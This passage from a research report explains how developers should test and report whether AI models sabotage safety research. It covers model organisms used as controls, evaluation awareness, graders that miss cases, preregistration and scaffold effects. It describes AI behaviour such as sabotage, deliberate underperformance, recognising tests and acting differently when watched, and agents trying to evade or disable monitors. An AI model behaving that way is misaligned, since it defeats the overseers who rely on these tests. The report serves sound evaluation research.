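Ordinary chats rarely give a model the chance to sabotage safety research. But the team also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model simulating the tools. When the simulator had access to the original session and code, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Cedar could replay its researchers' sessions in the same way to get a bound for real work instead of for 30 invented situations.

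Replay can't test a model on tasks that nobody gave its predecessor, and it still needs very large samples to find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI therefore recommends using replay to supplement red-teaming and other tests that target severe failures directly.

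## Which items matter most for a propensity claim

Few developers will disclose everything that CONSORT, STREAM and the EU Code together call for, so readers need to know which omissions should worry them most. Readers can rank the items by changing the answer to one, holding the rest of the report fixed, and checking whether the same conclusion still follows. For Cedar, the imaginary developer with 30 scenarios and 300 clean runs, the conclusion would still follow if it had rented its computers from another company, but not if it had tested a model it never released, because the result would not be about its product.

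Almost any item could ruin a claim if the answer were bad enough, so this order also allows for how likely a bad answer seems:

| | Item | An unfavourable answer | What a clean result then supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version and scaffold | The released model is a later version, or has tools that the tested one lacked | A conclusion about a different system |
| 2 | A test on a model known to have the propensity | The test found nothing there either | Nothing |
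| 3 | Evaluation awareness | The model recognised most scenarios | A conclusion about how it behaves when it suspects a test |
| 4 | Choice of scenarios, and dropped runs | Staff removed scenarios or runs after seeing what the model did | Very little, until someone reads what they removed |
| 5 | Missed cases in grading | The grader catches half of them | The same conclusion, but the true rate could be twice as high |
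| 6 | Training on similar tests | The model trained on near-copies of the scenarios | The conclusion that it learned to pass them |
| 7 | Access to reasoning | Evaluators saw only the model's actions | The same conclusion, with less confidence that its mistakes were innocent |
| 8 | Prespecified or exploratory search | Staff decided as they went along when to stop | The same conclusion, if they report every run |
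| 9 | Random trajectories | The developer published none | The same conclusion, on the developer's word |
| 10 | Conditions that would overturn the claim | The developer named none | The same conclusion today, with no warning of when it expires |

The model version and scaffold matter most because without them readers can't tell which system the claim describes. Both are easy to state, though a developer can get the scaffold wrong, as happened with the internet connection in the hacking exercises that Anthropic's partner built.

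More of these items become decisive for readers who need stronger evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Under Kaur's rule, it should accept the release only once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100. If it starts with even odds, it needs evidence that lowers them by a factor of 100. A flaw that cuts the strength of a clean result from a factor of 150 to a factor of 50 would therefore change this regulator's decision, but not the decision of someone who needs only a factor of ten.

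### Trying the test on a model that misbehaves

The most direct way to learn whether a test would catch sabotage is to try it on a model that commits sabotage. Natural examples are scarce, so evaluators usually have to train one. A model deliberately given a known trait is called a *model organism*, and it serves as a *positive control* when it goes through the same scenarios, scaffold and grader as the model of interest. This item ranks above the grader's error rate because it checks the whole process, not just the grading at the end.

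*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a check of a model grader that scores answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Before relying on it, the researchers gave it a misaligned reference, which it scored 0 for alignment and 85 for coherence, and an aligned one, which it scored 95 and 98. The high coherence score for the misaligned reference shows that the grader did not mark it down for being gibberish. They also gave it 400 answers from the model before any fine-tuning, and it marked none as misaligned, so there was no sign that it mistook the model's style for misalignment.

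The researchers then tried the grader on three published models that others had made misaligned. In a small sample, it flagged 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2% of the models' answers as misaligned. Even a model with a known problem may therefore behave well most of the time. At a rate of 6.7%, a test with only ten answers would contain no misaligned ones about half the time.

A control can also be too easy to detect. *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with implanted hidden behaviours, excludes models that freely confess because they are trivial to detect and poorly approximate concealed misalignment. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to discover the bias planted in each of a set of models. Its success rate had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the models stated their biases. A developer could therefore inflate its detection rate by choosing a control that readily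 states its trait. The developer should report how it trained the control and whether the control admits to the trait when asked.

Developers should also run the test on a model they have good reason to think is acceptable. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. When such a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by only a third. Five independent failures would still be weaker evidence than one failure of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Readers can't tell these two campaigns apart if the developer reports only the 90%.

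Detection rates also need uncertainty estimates, because controls take a lot of resources and samples tend to be small. *AuditBench* cites an exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. The detection rate was 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%.

### Recognition, reasoning and missed cases

A control that sabotages everything will also sabotage a test it has recognised. As Kaur points out, the rate at which the test detects it then overstates how well the test would detect a model that behaves well under evaluation. Even a developer with an excellent control therefore needs to address evaluation awareness separately.

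Recognition can also undermine a test less obviously, when a model suspects that it didn't write the earlier steps attributed to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had models continue half-finished misbehaviour, as in the UK AI Security Institute's continuation test, and then asked each model whether it had written the earlier steps. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. Evaluators who don't ask could attribute good behaviour to the model's character when this suspicion caused it.

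The 88% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no badly misaligned transcripts that the model had really written, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown one. Such false alarms can be common; on a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. The rate at which a model recognises tests means little without the rate at which it mistakes ordinary use for a test.

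For a cleaner measurement, the researchers inserted text into models' answers to harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text, and it identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text went. With two of the three kinds of insertion, it also returned to its usual preference in at least a quarter of cases while accepting the inserted text as its own, which counting only stated suspicions would have missed.

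Some of the clues came from the test software, which added tags visible only in the raw requests when evaluators reloaded GPT-5.2's conversations. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the text, and removing them changed the results substantially. A developer reporting on awareness should therefore check exactly what the model received. Better measurement is possible, but Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its current methods are imperfect.

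Access to the model's reasoning ranks lower because it mostly improves the answers to other items, such as those on evaluation awareness and grading. A developer with full access still needs a control condition and a grader whose accuracy has been measured.

Grading errors rank above it because graders can miss any number of cases without anyone noticing. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. When the result is clean, this check is useful only if the runs being checked include real or planted cases of the behavior. If a grader and an expert both mark all 300 of Cedar's runs as clean, they agree perfectly but may both have missed the same sabotage. OpenAI has taken a better approach with its monitoring systems. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested them on recorded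 and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

### What the developer chose

Suppose Cedar's staff drafted 50 scenarios and used 30. If they discarded the other 20 before running anything, because the simulated files looked fake, the clean result stands. If they discarded them after the model had done something odd in a few, the selection may have produced the result. The final set of 30 would look the same in both cases, so the report has to state when and why staff dropped any scenarios or runs. Even basic counts are often missing. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total.

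The report should also describe how long the scenarios were. Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. One-message tests can't rule that out, however many runs they include.

Training on similar tests is a matter of degree, since most developers train their models on examples of good conduct. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm in general, and recommends reporting results on paraphrases and on kinds of attack that the developer kept out of training. Cedar could similarly write five scenarios of a kind that never appeared in training. If the model sabotaged none of those either, the reader would have less reason to worry that training on similar tests explains the results on the other 25.

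How high random trajectories rank depends on whether the reader trusts the developer. If every other answer in a report is accurate, a few trajectories will seldom change the conclusion. But they can expose a wrong answer, such as a false claim that the scenarios look like ordinary work, so a reader who distrusts the developer should rank them near the top. Developers already draw such samples for their own use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's blog post on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, which a model graded for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Publishing some of them would be a small further step.

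The conditions that would overturn a claim come last only because they don't affect what a reader can conclude at publication. They matter much more once the model gets new tools or someone finds a flaw in the test.

### Human baselines and question formats

Claims about capability often compare a model with people, so readers need human scores to judge them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) accordingly gives human experts' scores on two biology tests, 31.0% and 22.0%. Its section on propensities reports a single assessment, which tests honesty by looking for answers that contradict the model's own knowledge. Human experts' scores would add little to that comparison.

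Comparing a model's sabotage rate with a human rate could even be misleading. If one researcher in 100 had falsified data at some point, a model that did so in one project in 100 might look no worse. But a company can run thousands of copies of that model at once, all with the same tendencies.

Question formats matter less because an agent working through a simulated research task has no list of options to guess from. Scenario details affect the results instead, as the renamed tool in PropensityBench showed, and the ranking includes them under the choice of scenarios.

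An exception is that question format is among the most important items to report when developers measure a propensity by asking the model what it would do. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that safety results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged.

### No study has tested the ranking

This order is a judgement, and others could reasonably rank the items differently. No published study appears to have tested such a ranking by measuring which disclosures help readers reach correct conclusions.

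Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a system for displaying evaluation results alongside the details needed to interpret them, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, partly to learn which details were "blocking" for their work and which merely enriched it. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, while every policy participant raised who had reported a result, so which items matter most probably depends on the reader. However, the interviews covered AI evaluations in general, and they recorded what people believed they needed, which may differ from what would improve their conclusions.

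Reuel and colleagues also collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Counting how often each one appears would not show which matter most either, since authors may repeat advice because it is easy to follow.

Two METR reviews offer a little evidence of what sways an experienced reader. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had less confidence in the company's alignment assessment because the model might have recognised the tests and because the assessment had missed some misbehaviour. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the possibility that misaligned reasoning had gone unseen lowered its confidence only slightly. Both reviews fit the order given here, but two reviews from one organisation are too few to test it properly.

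Researchers could properly test which items matter most by writing reports on a mix of ordinary models and model organisms, removing one item at random from each report, and having readers judge which models were misaligned. The items whose removal caused the most errors would rank highest.

### Model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the fullest argument for putting the scaffold first. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

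$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ the scaffold (including the prompt, memory, tools and user interface) and $C$ the context, meaning the users, the kind of task and the human oversight. A test of $M$ alone can't determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ stay fixed or make no difference.

Their example is a medical adviser that two clinics build on the same model. One clinic passes each question straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once, while the second waits until it has the missing facts. Testing the weights alone could not reveal this difference, because both systems have the same weights.

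Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with an audit of 16 benchmarks. Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as whether it measures how a model handles vague requests or repairs misunderstandings. None of the 16 got any credit for measuring whether a model helps users to check its answers. Only one got any for measuring users' control over how the model works, and that was partial. (One coder had given a further benchmark, HELM, partial credit for help with checking, but the final score was zero.)

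The audit is good evidence that popular benchmarks neglect these aspects. It did not measure how any model behaves. The 16 benchmarks are mostly general tests of accuracy, instruction-following and conversation, so the audit doesn't show that sabotage tests neglect them too. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a rubric based on AI safety research would have produced a different audit.

They also ran a small experiment with three models and four system prompts. One prompt was plain, and the others told the model to clarify the request, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its uncertainty and suggest ways to check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which gives 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which prompt was in use scored the answers from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user to check the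 answer, on the 12 questions that left out important details:

| Model | Plain | Clarify | Plan | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The prompt about checking raised Claude's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged. One clear difference of this kind is enough to prove that weights alone don't determine behaviour. The size of the difference is weaker evidence about propensities, because the prompt was an instruction to do what the coders were scoring, and Claude's jump shows that it followed that instruction. A sabotage evaluator would want to know whether changes that never mention sabotage affect how often it happens. The UK institute's experiments on environmental factors are better evidence on that question.

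The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers state. Each average covers 12 answers, the apparent pattern for Llama is not statistically significant, and the scaffolds differed only in their system prompts, not in tools or memory. The context hardly varied. The coders' high agreement comes from their second scoring of every transcript, after they had compared notes and tightened the definitions.

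To make claims match the evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an *alignment profile* with six rows. Cedar could fill it in like this:

| Row | Cedar's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim level (model, response, interaction or deployment) | Interaction: conduct during simulated research tasks |
| Model-level evidence | Training method; no training on these scenarios |
| Interactional evidence | No confirmed sabotage in 300 runs; the template's eight aspects not measured |
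| Scaffold, and whether it varied | One coding scaffold with a terminal and a notebook; held fixed |
| Deployment context | Simulated laboratory; human review not simulated |
| Scope of the claim | The release version, in this scaffold, on tasks like the 30 tested |

"Not measured" is an acceptable entry, and it is useful because it narrows the claim. A developer could still write it in every row of the template to avoid awkward questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that such a profile would be visibly inconsistent with a claim about real deployments, and any reviewer could object.

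That works for the last row, which is the best part of the template because it requires developers to replace "the model is aligned" with a statement about one version in one scaffold. But the template has no row for the number of runs, the grader, a positive control or evaluation awareness. Birch, the developer that reported only that it "tested the model extensively", could complete all six rows honestly and still leave readers unable to judge its result.

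A scaffold can improve behaviour or make it worse, so evidence from one set-up does not set a bound on claims about another. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on claims about higher ones, which would mean a deployed system could only do worse than its model. Their own results contradict this, since Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one.

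### Can evaluators preregister an adaptive search?

A skilled red-teamer chooses each prompt after reading the last reply and can't list the prompts in advance. Evaluators can still register the procedure.

Exploration is also less of a threat to a clean result than to a positive one. Extra analyses of a drug trial can make an ineffective drug look beneficial, but a search for sabotage is more likely to find some the longer it continues. A long improvised search that finds nothing is therefore better evidence than a short planned one, provided the developer reports all of it. The registered plan should set a minimum amount of searching and let evaluators do more.

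| Fix in advance | Leave open |
|---|---|
| The model version, scaffold and access to reasoning | The wording of prompts |
| What counts as sabotage, and who decides | New scenarios that earlier runs suggest |
| The minimum number of hours and separate campaigns | Further campaigns |
| When to stop, and when to drop a run | Which leads to follow first |
| The control model, and how often the test must catch it | Extra controls |
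| The result that would overturn the claim | Analyses of anything unexpected |

Under Kaur's definition, a campaign counts as separate only if it starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the previous attempt. Rolling a conversation back and trying another branch doesn't count.

The greatest danger comes from work done before the official test. Cedar's staff might try eight system prompts, see questionable behaviour under two, and build the final scenarios around a third. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template that requires researchers to disclose how many prompt versions they explored, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They must also declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. If the evaluators then see something they hadn't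 planned for, such as a model editing an off-limits file, they can report it as an exploratory finding.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by fixing the protocol before the models to be tested exist. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies. They then registered the full protocol, including rules for which future models would qualify. They used the first qualifying model to appear, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups. They could not have adjusted the protocol to suit Grok 4.20, because nobody outside its developer could have tried the model by then.

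A developer testing its own model has no such protection, since its staff can use early versions for months. It would have to file the plan with an outside party before training had gone far. But scenarios that led the previous model to misbehave may not have the same effect on the new one, so a plan written that early may miss problems. The UK institute's sabotage tests of GPT-5 may have had this weakness. The best design would combine a fixed set of scenarios, which allows a fair comparison between models, with an open-ended search tailored to the new model, and would report the two sets of results separately.

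Hardly anyone preregisters evaluations yet. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* holds more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks and has a field for a link to a preregistration, which Reuel and colleagues found empty in every record. The database draws on existing leaderboards and benchmark documentation, so it may have missed some registrations, but probably not many.

### Three conclusions from one clean result

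Suppose that Cedar tested the release version in the coding scaffold that its own researchers use. It also trained a copy of the model to sabotage research, and the same test caught the copy. Cedar could still describe its clean result badly in two ways. The first is to claim too much:

> Our model does not sabotage safety research.

This claim covers every scaffold, every kind of research and every trigger, but Cedar tried only one scaffold and 30 tasks. It also leaves out the 15 scenarios that the model recognised as tests. Adding "we believe" would not narrow the claim.

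The second is to claim too little:

> Because the model can recognise tests, our results are not evidence of how it behaves in real work.

Such an empty conclusion discards information. The model did not appear to recognise the other 15 scenarios, and if it sabotaged half of all such tasks, the chance of a clean result would be far below 1 in 1,000. Kaur similarly criticises developers' reports on harmful requests, arguing that a clean run on a public test set can support a stronger claim about common failures than any system card now makes. An empty conclusion is also convenient for a developer, because no later incident could contradict it.

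Cedar's evidence supports something in between:

> We found no confirmed sabotage in 300 runs of the release version in our coding scaffold. The same test detected sabotage by a copy of the model that we had trained to sabotage research. The model recognised half of the scenarios as tests. The other half are evidence against a frequent tendency to sabotage tasks like these, with an upper bound of 17% under the assumptions in our appendix. We have little evidence about rarer sabotage, triggers we did not try, or other scaffolds. We will withdraw this conclusion if the model gains tools that it lacked in the test, or if we learn that it recognised more of the scenarios than we thought.

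The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* has a similar but shorter conclusion. Cedar's version adds the control, the bound and the grounds for withdrawal, so a reader who disagrees with one of its assumptions can work out how much of the conclusion still holds.
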